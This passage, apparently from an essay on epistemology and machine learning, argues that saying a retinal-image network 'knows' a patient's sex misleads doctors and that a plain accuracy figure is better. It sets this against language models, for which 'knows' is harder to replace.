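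The philosophical accounts have nevertheless been useful in choosing what to measure. Davies's condition requires comparing healthy and diseased eyes, which someone who had only the average interchange accuracy might not think to do. Goldman's barn example is a good reason to report errors separately for each group of patients. A short word like "knows" is also useful because a doctor cannot read a full causal analysis before every decision.

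The word "knows" can mislead because it suggests all four kinds of knowledge at once. A doctor who hears that the network knows a patient's sex may expect it to be reliable on unusual eyes, to recognise when a photograph is too poor to judge, and to notice if its answer conflicts with the patient's records. The invented profile supports none of these expectations. For the retinal network, "sorts photographs from this clinic correctly 86 per cent of the time" is nearly as short and much less likely to mislead. "Knows" is harder to replace for a language model that states a fact, reasons from it and corrects itself when challenged, because no single score covers all these abilities.
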